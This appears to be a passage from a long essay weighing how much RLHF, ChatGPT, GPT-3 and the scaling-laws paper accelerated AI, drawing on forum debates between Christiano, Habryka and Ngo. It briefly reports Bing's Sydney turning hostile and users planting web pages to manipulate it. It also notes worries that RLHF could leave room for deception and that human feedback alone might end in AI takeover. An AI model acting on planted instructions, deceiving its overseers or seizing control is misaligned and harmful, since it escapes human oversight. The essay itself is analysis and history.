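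Developers have continued to train models on preferences, though many have changed their methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop, and Meta used the method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Anthropic had already replaced many of the human judgements with an AI system's. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, using reinforcement learning mainly on problems whose answers a program could check, but it also used reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

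These published recipes complicate both sides' arguments. Well-funded companies probably wouldn't keep paying for the extra steps if supervised fine-tuning worked as well. But alternatives appeared quickly, which suggests that the 2017 version of RLHF could be replaced, at least once other researchers were working hard on the problem. ChatGPT may have been the reason they were.

### Bing's Sydney

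In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users found that it called itself Sydney and could become hostile and strange in long conversations. Habryka saw this as a natural experiment. He believed Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best technique after RLHF, and thought the result was so bad that it was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

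Habryka relied on the writer Gwern's guesses about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Ngo now states as a fact that Sydney wasn't trained with RLHF, but nobody in the 2023 exchange produced a statement from Microsoft or OpenAI confirming this. Microsoft did confirm in March 2023 that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, but that doesn't settle how it trained the chatbot. If anything, it makes Sydney and ChatGPT harder to compare, because ChatGPT launched on an older model.

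Even if Gwern guessed correctly, Sydney might be a poor example of supervised fine-tuning. A commenter who accepted Gwern's account thought Microsoft had done the training much worse than one could with highly rated examples. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which the commenter didn't see even in text-davinci-002 or an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he was sceptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would continue to fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

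Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. ChatGPT couldn't search when it launched, so hostile users had fewer ways to attack it.

Still, the argument about Sydney led to a better idea of what RLHF might be for. One commenter, who admitted to knowing little about RLHF, guessed that it improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. Another noted that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model will hold up when people try to abuse it. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public may care mostly about its worst answers. If so, Christiano's comparisons on ordinary tasks could be accurate and still miss most of RLHF's commercial value. *LIMA* also reports that its model was weakest in this respect.

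Microsoft's response supports Christiano, at least partly. It kept Sydney online and limited how long users could talk to it. A very large company was still willing to offer a bad chatbot with a crude restriction. Christiano had predicted something like this in his original post, where he wrote that "other hacky techniques can do quite a lot to fix obvious problems".

### Who else would have built it

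Even if no other method would have worked as well, another company might eventually have built RLHF, as Christiano always expected. He thought that in a world without RLHF, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well.

His expectation is less certain because companies don't always notice valuable techniques quickly, and Habryka pointed out that they hadn't noticed this one. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no laboratory that cared mainly about capabilities had set up its own RLHF process. He excluded Anthropic because many of its employees had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger.

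Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, in Christiano's view, had turned to language models because GPT-3 did so well. Christiano was confident that, without him, Schulman would still have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed by this argument because Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and someone who argued forcefully that the work would remove a commercial bottleneck might have talked him out of it. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

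Neither of them could prove what Schulman would have done. Habryka thought RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence. DeepMind's Sparrow doesn't qualify, because Irving, who led the work, had come from OpenAI. Sparrow did convince DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had expected reinforcement learning to be too easy a method to work. Ngo quotes him as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Hassabis was comparing RLHF with networks that nobody had fine-tuned, as in the comparisons with GPT-3, and not with the next best method.

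OpenAI had customers for a supervised model that followed instructions before it finished the RLHF version. Most of the prompts in the InstructGPT experiment came from customers using earlier versions of the model, which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI could plausibly have turned that supervised model into a chatbot, but it is hard to know whether people would have liked it.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

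Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought in $10 billion of investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. He listed other influences on investment, including GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions, and the existence of OpenAI. He complained that if Habryka estimated each one's effect in the same way, the effects would add up to vastly more than the total investment.

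Habryka then explained his working. He guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, including what large companies spent internally. He thought this total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on products:

$$\$200\text{bn} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = \$50\text{bn} \qquad \$500\text{bn} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = \$125\text{bn}$$

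So $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of the variation that products could explain, which he thought was about right for the most successful AI product ever.

Most of the disagreement about the $10 billion then disappeared. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so much as AI investment, and was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 per cent. He also withdrew part of his objection that many effects of this size would add up to an absurd total. If 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total swing is only $100 billion, because $\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$.

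Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

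Habryka's estimate was higher mainly because he thought the investment that followed ChatGPT was unusually dangerous. Much AI investment pays for ordinary applications, but he expected a good part of this money to go directly towards AGI, and guessed that each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. This raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to between three and ten. Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

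The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. It pairs the ends of Christiano's ranges, so 2 per cent more investment corresponds to a speed-up of one week and 5 per cent to two weeks. The last two columns show how much of the speed-up is due to RLHF, first if it was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, which was Habryka's minimum, and then if it was responsible for a tenth, which is an invented figure for someone who mostly agrees with Christiano.

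| Assumption (all results are arithmetic, not anyone's forecast) | ChatGPT's whole effect | RLHF responsible for half | RLHF responsible for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn added to $500bn | 1 week | 3–4 days | Under a day |
| $10bn added to $200bn | 2 weeks | 1 week | 1–2 days |
| $10bn added to $150bn | Nearly 3 weeks | 9 days | 2 days |
| $10bn added to $200bn, counted three times over | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 days |
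| $10bn added to $200bn, counted five times over | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| $15bn added to $200bn, counted five times over | 15 weeks | 7–8 weeks | 10–11 days |

The $150 billion row is based on another commenter's objection that Habryka's total was inflated. If four technology companies each invested $50 billion, and each employee cost $900,000 in salary and equipment, every company would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The commenter thought a combined $50 billion for the large companies was more realistic. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations gives $150 billion. The same $10 billion is a bigger share of this smaller total, which makes ChatGPT look worse.

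UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. A commenter, apparently Habryka, later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, and the last row uses this revised figure.

ChatGPT's effect is fifteen times larger in the bottom row than in the top row. But the answer depends about as much on how much credit RLHF gets for ChatGPT as on how much ChatGPT affected AI. Accepting the bottom row and giving RLHF a tenth of the credit results in about ten days, while accepting the second row and giving it half results in seven.

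### When the boom would have started otherwise

Christiano's most important objection, which is not in the table, was that he thought people would soon have noticed how good language models were even without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same increase in investment, ChatGPT added 15 weeks of extra investment rather than a year. This reduces the $10 billion to about $3 billion, and the two weeks in the table's second row to four days.

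The same date can also support an estimate less favorable to Christiano. If ChatGPT started a years-long boom, and everything afterwards happened 15 weeks earlier than it otherwise would have, then it brought AGI forward by up to 15 weeks, which is close to the top of Habryka's range. The real figure would probably be lower, because chips and algorithms would have continued to improve while investors waited. But if the next chatbot to impress the public had been a year away, the upper limit would be 52 weeks. The estimate depends far more on when that chatbot would have appeared than on whether the first year's investment was $10 billion or $15 billion.

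Christiano and Habryka made their estimates before most of the spending took place. The size of the boom that Ngo describes doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it, though a reader today may think Habryka was too cautious because the boom is far larger than a 2 to 5 per cent increase. Christiano said he generally put more weight on fundamentals, while Habryka saw more room for chance. Someone with Christiano's view will see the spending as proof that language models were valuable enough to attract it no matter who released the first popular chatbot.

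Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more than ChatGPT to increase investment. He also worried that ChatGPT had brought Microsoft and Google into the race, an effect that a number of weeks doesn't capture. He considered them much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and thought they would make regulation harder. A commenter answered that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and that a sudden shock might make the public more willing to regulate AI.

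### What evidence would settle the two claims

OpenAI may already have much of the evidence about RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT. The useful test would compare two chatbots built from the same base model with the same number of hours of human work, one trained with RLHF and the other only on demonstrations. Researchers outside OpenAI could run it now on an open model. They would need to offer both chatbots through the same free interface, assign users at random, count how many came back a month later, and pay people to provoke the worst answers they could. Habryka would have a strong case if the chatbot trained only on demonstrations kept failing as Sydney did. Christiano would have one if that chatbot retained nearly as many users as the RLHF version and needed only a few crude restrictions. Adding a third chatbot, trained on highly rated answers as text-davinci-002 was, would separate the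 value of people's ratings from the value of reinforcement learning.

A plain statement from Microsoft about how it trained Sydney would help too, and would cost almost nothing.

Company budgets are probably the best evidence of ChatGPT's effect on investment. ChatGPT caused less of the spending than Habryka believed if Google and Microsoft had approved large increases in AI spending for 2023 before they saw it, and more if they discarded their plans in December 2022. Their release schedules matter even more. A Google plan from October 2022 to launch a chatbot the following spring would strongly support Christiano's argument, unless the people behind it were safety researchers who had come from OpenAI.

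## Whether GPT-3 and the scaling laws brought large models forward

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI, but both suspected that the earlier work on large models had sped it up more. If they are right, the forums have spent most of their time arguing about the project that had the smaller effect.

A forum comment, apparently by Christiano, explains why GPT-3 might matter more than RLHF. The commenter thinks AI researchers have long put too much effort into clever ideas and too little money into building bigger networks. In the commenter's view, most of safety researchers' clever ideas have made no difference to progress, but OpenAI corrected the field's mistake by training GPT-3 sooner than somebody else would have. The commenter adds that some people who cared about safety did this deliberately, expecting a big advance in capabilities, so it was not an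 accidental by-product of safety work.

That last point makes GPT-3 harder to excuse than RLHF. A researcher who tries to make models do what people want can say that making them easier to sell was a side effect, but a team that trains the largest language model in the world to see how much more it can do has to defend its decision to train the model.

### Why a safety team wanted bigger models

The best evidence of what the team thought at the time is Dario Amodei's 2019 remark to Karen Hao that learning from human feedback needed a stronger language model. Hao published it in 2025, but Amodei said it before GPT-3 existed, so he wasn't trying to justify a boom after the fact.

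The papers on the models give a different reason. Brown, Mann and colleagues say in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, that they wanted a model that could learn a new task from a few examples, as people can. They discuss misuse and bias at length, but as consequences of the model rather than reasons to build it.

By March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, several of the people who had built GPT-3 were running Anthropic. In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes an interview from that month in which Amodei described the group's work at OpenAI as a bet on "scaling plus safety", then rephrased this as safety with an eye to scaling as a big part of the path to AGI. The interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, also lists GPT-3 and scaling laws among the things the team was known for, then adds that its members had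 "also done a lot of different safety research together". This is only a spoken remark, but it seems to treat scaling and safety research as separate things that the same people did.

Anthropic's founders describe a much closer connection between safety work and scaling in a conversation the company published in late 2024. Amodei says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing ones weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, says the scaling work was part of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take both the team and safety seriously. Amodei agrees. Another founder says they had worried that a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people, and that a language model would have to absorb a lot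 of people's unspoken knowledge.

Amodei gave the feedback argument before GPT-3, while the other two are on record only from years later. They could still be true, since people don't announce every reason. But calling even the feedback argument "the whole reason" is too strong.

GPT-3's size suggests that the team also wanted a large model for reasons besides making human feedback work. GPT-3 had about 26 times as many parameters as the largest model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with human feedback in 2020, which had 6.7 billion. The small InstructGPT model that labellers preferred to GPT-3 had fewer parameters than GPT-2. Some overshooting was understandable, because nobody in 2019 knew how big a model would have to be before feedback worked well. Geoffrey Irving's recollection, which Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book, also suggests trial and error. The team had struggled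 to get language models to obey instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

Hao reports that Amodei had come to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as quickly as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it would have a longer lead in which to make the model safe. According to Ngo, he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. In Hao's account, other leaders backed him for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, and Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile.

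Paul Christiano's opposition to the strategy inside OpenAI, which Ngo reports in *What just happened?*, is another problem for the feedback argument, because he needed stronger models for RLHF as much as anyone. Ngo doesn't say why he opposed it. Christiano may have thought the existing models were good enough, or that the research wasn't worth the acceleration. Either way, the person best placed to judge the need for bigger models did not find it obvious.

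The forecasting argument is a better reason for studying scaling than for training GPT-3, because a forecast requires only a series of small models. The argument also fits how the group had worked before. The founders describe *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an earlier paper that some of them wrote, as partly a political project. One of them says he talked to 20 researchers at Google's AI laboratory to build support for it, at a time when many people in the field didn't take safety seriously. They quite plausibly hoped that a good forecast would also persuade people to take safety seriously. But an accurate forecast that bigger models will work also gives other people an excellent reason to build them.

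Ngo has heard a version of the third argument from people at DeepMind, who said that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning. He doubts they were sincere. Someone afraid of reinforcement learning should be very reluctant to pioneer RLHF, he says, but safety researchers at all three companies built large language models and then applied RLHF to them. This argument isn't decisive, because a short course of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model is very different from training an agent on rewards alone. Someone could sincerely fear the second and still accept the first.

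Most obviously, the early reasons for scaling lack a stopping point. If the aim was a model good enough for feedback, the team could have named a test and stopped scaling once a model passed it. One of the founders recalls that he and Christiano discussed capping the size of models until somebody had solved certain safety problems, but that conversation took place in late 2022, more than two years after GPT-3. It led to Anthropic's policy of tying safety measures to capability thresholds.

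### What the scaling laws predicted

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that in the mid-2010s some of the company's future founders noticed that bigger systems were consistently smarter, and that the computation used for the largest ones was growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 they expressed the relationship between scale and performance as precise laws, which helped to justify training GPT-3. On this account, the laws mattered because they showed that the next model would probably work.

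OpenAI published the resulting paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in January 2020. Its first author was Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, and its last was Amodei. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

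They found that loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law. For a model with $N$ parameters (leaving out those that merely encode its vocabulary) and plenty of training data, it is roughly

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 at 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, and 1.93 at 15 billion, a fall of 16 per cent. Perplexity, the measure on which GPT-2 had done well in 2019, falls from about ten to about seven. A further tenfold increase, to 150 billion parameters, lowers the loss by another 16 per cent and perplexity to about five.

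Similar curves describe the effects of data and computation. Ten times more data reduces the loss by about 20 per cent if the model is big enough to use it, and ten times more computation, divided sensibly between model size and data, reduces it by about 11 per cent. The exact shape of the network hardly matters within broad limits. The gains from a tenfold increase are modest and could have discouraged people, but those who believed the laws were impressed that the curves showed no sign of levelling off.

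Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the computation to make their model a little over five times bigger but train it on less than twice as much data. They recommended stopping training well before the model has finished improving, because a large model learns more from each token than a small one. GPT-3 followed this pattern, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and a comparatively modest amount of training text.

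Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.93 what a model can do. Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full-sized model almost never got them wrong. The loss had fallen smoothly between the two, much as the scaling laws predicted. Someone who trusted the scaling paper would have expected GPT-3 to predict text better, but would have needed its test results to know that it could add.

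### Two studies that nobody called safety research

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found such curves before Kaplan and colleagues did. Their December 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They found that a better model design usually shifted the curve without making it steeper, and they recommended using the curves to set targets and plan computer systems. They described the work as engineering and did not mention the dangers of advanced AI.

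This is fairly good evidence that somebody would have found scaling laws for large language models without OpenAI's safety team. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Amodei and at least two of the study's authors had worked on the same speech recognition project at Baidu. But the Baidu paper also shows that publishing a scaling law wasn't enough to get companies to build very large models. For more than two years after it reported that error fell predictably with scale, no company responded by training a model the size of GPT-3.

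Hestness and colleagues found that data should grow faster than the model, but Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both should grow at the same rate. They had trained more than 400 models to measure the trade-off. They thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly by using the same training schedule for models that saw different amounts of data, which made long training runs look less useful than they were.

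DeepMind tested the conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so training the two models took about the same computation. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On an exam covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent and Gopher averaged 60 per cent. It also took much less computation to run, since every answer requires a pass through all the parameters.

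| | Hestness and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and year | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 | DeepMind, 2022 |
| What to increase fastest | Data | Model size | Both equally |
| Safety purpose in the paper | None | None | None |
| Safety purpose claimed later | None known | Yes, by Anthropic's founders | None known |
| Ngo's essay | Not discussed | One ambivalent passage and a retracted criticism | Not discussed |

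Chinchilla's recipe was probably a more useful technique than Kaplan's. It gave developers a better model for the same money, and Meta relied on it a year later when it designed LLaMA, the model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned for *LIMA*. The advice in Kaplan's paper led companies to build models that were too big for the text they trained on. This advice slowed the field slightly, so if the paper sped up AI, it did so mainly by persuading people that scale would work.

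Critics who care only about the pace of AI should therefore have at least as much to say about Chinchilla as about Kaplan's paper. Ngo treats them differently because he assumes that nearly all capabilities researchers follow local incentives, while he holds alignment researchers to a higher standard because he thinks they consider their effect on the world more earnestly. On that view, a DeepMind team that never claimed to be slowing AI down hasn't broken a promise. This is a defensible standard for judging people, but it shouldn't affect estimates of what the two papers did. In any case, Kaplan's paper has attracted so little criticism that the difference is small.

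### Whether OpenAI held the paper back

Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, despite how likely it was to accelerate AI. A commenter on *What just happened?* replied that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months. Another commenter had heard years earlier, from a source they considered well placed, that Amodei opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo knew otherwise. Ngo did not. He had inferred Amodei's attitude because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author.

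Ngo was still puzzled that a paper could come out over the objections of the person in charge, and he suspected the source was being too charitable to Amodei. But he accepted that his claim was no longer strong enough to keep, and retracted it.

The evidence for the delay is thin. A delay would fit Anthropic's statement that the team developed the laws in 2019, but so would an ordinary few months of writing and checking. Amodei's reported opposition to publishing is hearsay from an anonymous source, though it fits what Hao says about his strategy. If he wanted OpenAI to build the biggest model first and have time to make it safe, he would not have wanted to explain to Google why bigger models work. Ngo took the publication as a sign that Amodei wasn't following a coherent plan, but if Amodei argued against publishing and lost, his plan was more coherent than the publication suggests.

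A delay would also have suited OpenAI commercially. Its staff could use the results to plan GPT-3 while everyone else had only the Baidu paper, so six months of silence doesn't show that OpenAI was worried about speeding up AI. The silence also may not have slowed its rivals much, since none of the large companies rushed to act on the paper once it was out.

### Whom GPT-3 persuaded

GPT-3 would have been cheap for a large technology company. If each chip performed 28 trillion useful operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour to rent, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would come to 130,000 chip-days, or about $4.7 million. Training would have taken 13 days on the 10,000 chips that Microsoft was about to deliver to OpenAI. This leaves out salaries, failed runs and the cost of building the machine, but Google could easily have spent several times as much. So others didn't build GPT-3 mainly because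 they didn't believe it was worth building.

Many people at OpenAI didn't believe it either. Hao reports that researchers then considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model, and that many of Amodei's colleagues thought it absurd to use all 10,000 at once. At DeepMind, Ngo recalls, the few people thinking seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need a body, or at least a simulated one. In 2019 Jan Leike gave DeepMind's safety team a talk arguing that AGI might be only about six years away, based on intuitions about scale much like Amodei's. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody there except Shane Legg was sympathetic.

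Hao's account of what happened after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020 is consistent across companies. The researchers were impressed and their bosses weren't:

- At Google, Jeff Dean, who ran its research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't adopt the plan until ChatGPT frightened them.
- Researchers at Meta asked for resources to build large language models, were turned down, and scraped together what they could.
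- Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu took more interest in large models but treated them as one more line of research.
- DeepMind moved furthest. GPT-3 persuaded it to put more resources into language models, which Irving had been recommending since he arrived from OpenAI.

The models that followed show some of this influence. Huawei announced one with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and the Israeli company AI21 announced one with 178 billion that August. In May 2022 Meta's researchers released one with 175 billion, deliberately matched to GPT-3. It seems unlikely that so many teams chose that size independently.

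But companies were already building bigger models before GPT-3. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google followed with 11 billion, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced one with 17 billion. That is about eleven times GPT-2's size, one year after GPT-2. At the same rate somebody would have reached 175 billion in early 2021, around nine months after OpenAI did. Google also published a translation model with 600 billion parameters a month after the GPT-3 paper, far too soon to be a response. (It used only a small part of its network for each word, so it needed much less computation than its size suggests.)

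The nine months could be too short, because the trend was partly a reaction to GPT-2. Without that model, for which Amodei and his colleagues were also partly responsible, Nvidia and Microsoft might have been less interested in the kind of network OpenAI was using. And a company that builds a 17-billion-parameter model won't necessarily build one ten times bigger. One commenter on *What just happened?* put the safety community's whole contribution at two to four years at the very most, arguing that unrelated organisations had been scaling up neural networks since 2012. Hao's claim that the race could only have started at OpenAI is hard to reconcile with her own evidence that researchers at Google and Meta wanted to build large models and lacked only permission.

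GPT-2 also helped OpenAI pay for GPT-3. Bill Gates was the holdout at Microsoft on investing in OpenAI, and wanted an AI system that could read books and answer questions about science. In April 2019 a small group of OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which could do a little of this. According to Hao, the demonstration won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead, and the deal supplied the chips for GPT-3. If she is right, OpenAI might not have been able to afford GPT-3 without the team's early scaling.

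Even on a cautious estimate, GPT-3 seems to have brought advanced AI forward more than RLHF did. If GPT-3 put the field nine months ahead, and three-quarters of that lead disappeared as competitors caught up and chips improved, advanced AI would still arrive about ten weeks sooner. The earlier calculations put RLHF's effect at seven to eight weeks at most, and at only days on Christiano's assumptions. The estimates for GPT-3 and RLHF partly overlap, since ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3 and some of its effect belongs to both.

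It is less clear how much of the ten weeks to attribute to people motivated by safety. Alec Radford had started the GPT series without them, and Sutskever would have pushed for larger models whatever Amodei did. OpenAI would almost certainly have built some successor to GPT-2. But Hao says that some of the company's researchers wanted to scale up more gradually, and that Amodei insisted on using every chip. If he had lost that argument, OpenAI might have spent the summer of 2020 showing people a model about as big as Microsoft's, and Jeff Dean might have had no reason to ask for a giant one.

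## Whether the effects could have been foreseen

Everyone who estimates how far RLHF and GPT-3 sped up AI knows how ChatGPT turned out, but the researchers didn't when they did the work. The fairest evidence of what they should have expected is therefore what people wrote before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. There isn't much of it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo names four public discussions from that period that challenged or defended OpenAI and its rivals, and says there were very few others.

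### Early objections to OpenAI

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) within a week of OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's founders planned to share their findings freely so that no single company would control AI. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so the most careless person in the world would determine how quickly AI is developed.

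Some of Alexander's reasoning has held up well. He had heard from people in the field that competition was increasing, and he feared it would displace caution. He also guessed that researchers might need only a few basic principles, and could then reach and surpass human intelligence mostly by simulating more neurons. OpenAI made a similar bet when it built GPT-3.

But Alexander expected the harm to come from OpenAI sharing too much, whereas its later critics mostly blame it for starting a race with models it kept on its own computers. Someone who followed his advice in 2019 would have praised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2. He also relied heavily on the possibility of a sudden jump, in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about a month. Language models have improved quickly, but over years rather than weeks.

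Not everyone who shared his fears agreed with his conclusion. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement about openness within the AI safety community, and thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI. An observer in 2016 could have found safety arguments both for and against openness.

Ben Hoffman came closer to the later complaint in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He argued that if OpenAI was working on something that led to superintelligence, its existence would start an arms race with DeepMind, which until then had enough of a lead to stop and check its work. If it wasn't, he thought, OpenAI would draw money and attention away from organisations working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had just made its biggest grant ever, to OpenAI, which was more than its recent grants to four safety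 organisations combined. Hoffman expected that an organisation focused on capabilities would come to dominate the public image of AI safety, and Ngo made much the same complaint nine years later.

Hoffman described the race more clearly than any other critic, but he thought the second case more likely. He suspected that OpenAI and DeepMind were mostly not working on anything very relevant to superintelligence, and if so, he thought their results were worth sharing. His argument also applied to OpenAI as a whole and gave no reason to avoid one project more than another. He singled out Christiano, his former housemate, as one of the most careful thinkers he knew and said Christiano was still doing safety work. Christiano and colleagues published their paper on learning from human preferences a couple of months later.

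A commenter on Hoffman's post had worked at a machine-learning start-up where staff discussed superintelligence over lunch and took it fairly seriously as a distant problem. Their models had trouble keeping track of what a user wanted in a conversation, and none of the staff could imagine how such systems would suddenly lead to general intelligence. If people who built dialogue systems found good dialogue so hard in 2017, it is difficult to blame RLHF researchers that year for not expecting a chatbot to set off an investment boom.

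Hoffman also wrote that he had found nobody in the AI risk community who would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. He was not a neutral observer, but if his account is even roughly right, worry about OpenAI was common in private long before it was common in print.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the GPT-3 paper, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risks. Ngo admits downvoting the post. Shimi's question was close to the present dispute because it covered accidental harm by well-meaning people, and he could ask it because GPT-3 had given him a concrete example.

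One reply explained that the question was hard to discuss in public because people speak publicly both to work out what is true and to coordinate with each other, and the two are difficult to separate. Someone who already thinks OpenAI is dangerous may choose words to persuade, and readers who know this will discount what they say. Some people who foresaw harm may therefore have decided that saying so would do no good, so the sparse public record before 2022 is a poor guide to what people believed.

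The matter was still unsettled in an exchange that apparently dates from 2021. One participant thought the race was already out of control and doubted that GPT-3 had escalated it any more than DeepMind's Go-playing program had in 2016. Another thought that founding OpenAI had been a mistake, but granted that it might not have been if an arms race was inevitable. Christiano and Habryka had the same argument about counterfactuals in 2023, but they used dollar figures.

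Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT at OpenAI, published a partial defence of the company in August 2022 called *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He disputed, among other beliefs, that its leaders dismissed existential risk and that the company was unaware of the dangers of a race. If he was right about the second, OpenAI can't also defend itself by saying that nobody there had thought of those dangers.

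The commenters also returned to the grant that had bothered Hoffman. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's chief executive had joined OpenAI's board, hoping to improve the company's approach to safety. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had instead influenced Open Philanthropy, because OpenAI later made two people close to the chief executive vice-presidents. Somebody else thought each side had been trying to capture the other.

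### Leaving RLHF to the companies

None of these objections was about human feedback, but in 2022 people on the forums asked whether safety researchers should be working on it.

One commenter tentatively suggested that the big AI companies would use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by default, since they would obviously train their systems to do what the companies wanted. On this view, safety researchers should leave RLHF to capabilities researchers, who had to work it out for their products anyway, and should study how it would fail. The commenter wasn't confident in this view and was mainly asking for reactions.

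The respondent liked it as a general rule but saw exceptions. RLHF might be important enough to work on even if others were doing so too. Safety researchers might also try versions that companies wouldn't, as the research group Redwood did when it tried to make a reward model's errors extremely rare. The respondent also counted it as progress that everyone now expected companies to use something like RLHF, since ten years earlier people had despaired of writing human values into a reward function by hand.

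This exchange is evidence for both sides. It shows that before ChatGPT, an ordinary forum commenter could treat RLHF's usefulness for products as obvious. It also supports Christiano's claim that companies would have arrived at RLHF without him. Neither person said that if companies needed RLHF, safety researchers who supplied it early might be speeding them up. The commenter complained instead that the researchers were wasting their time.

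Another questioner did raise the effect on capabilities, saying that some critics thought RLHF taught a model brittle preferences that left room for deception, and so brought more dangerous capabilities closer. The questioner asked why safety-minded people worked on it. The reply gave three reasons. The first was that human feedback was better than the automatic rewards laboratories might otherwise rely on, such as winning games or proving theorems, so it seemed good to move their culture towards it. The other two were that harder methods needed RLHF as a foundation and as a baseline, which Christiano later argued in his 2023 defence.

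People were already giving those two reasons in 2022, so Christiano didn't invent them in response to ChatGPT. According to the same reply, Christiano was among those who agreed that human feedback alone would probably end in AI systems taking over, so RLHF's advocates weren't claiming to have solved the problem. The reply recommended that safety researchers spend little more time refining plain RLHF, but it didn't say how much the work might speed up AI, although the questioner had just raised that danger. There is much less sign that the advocates had considered the harm RLHF might do than that they had considered its usefulness for safety.

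### Yudkowsky's praise

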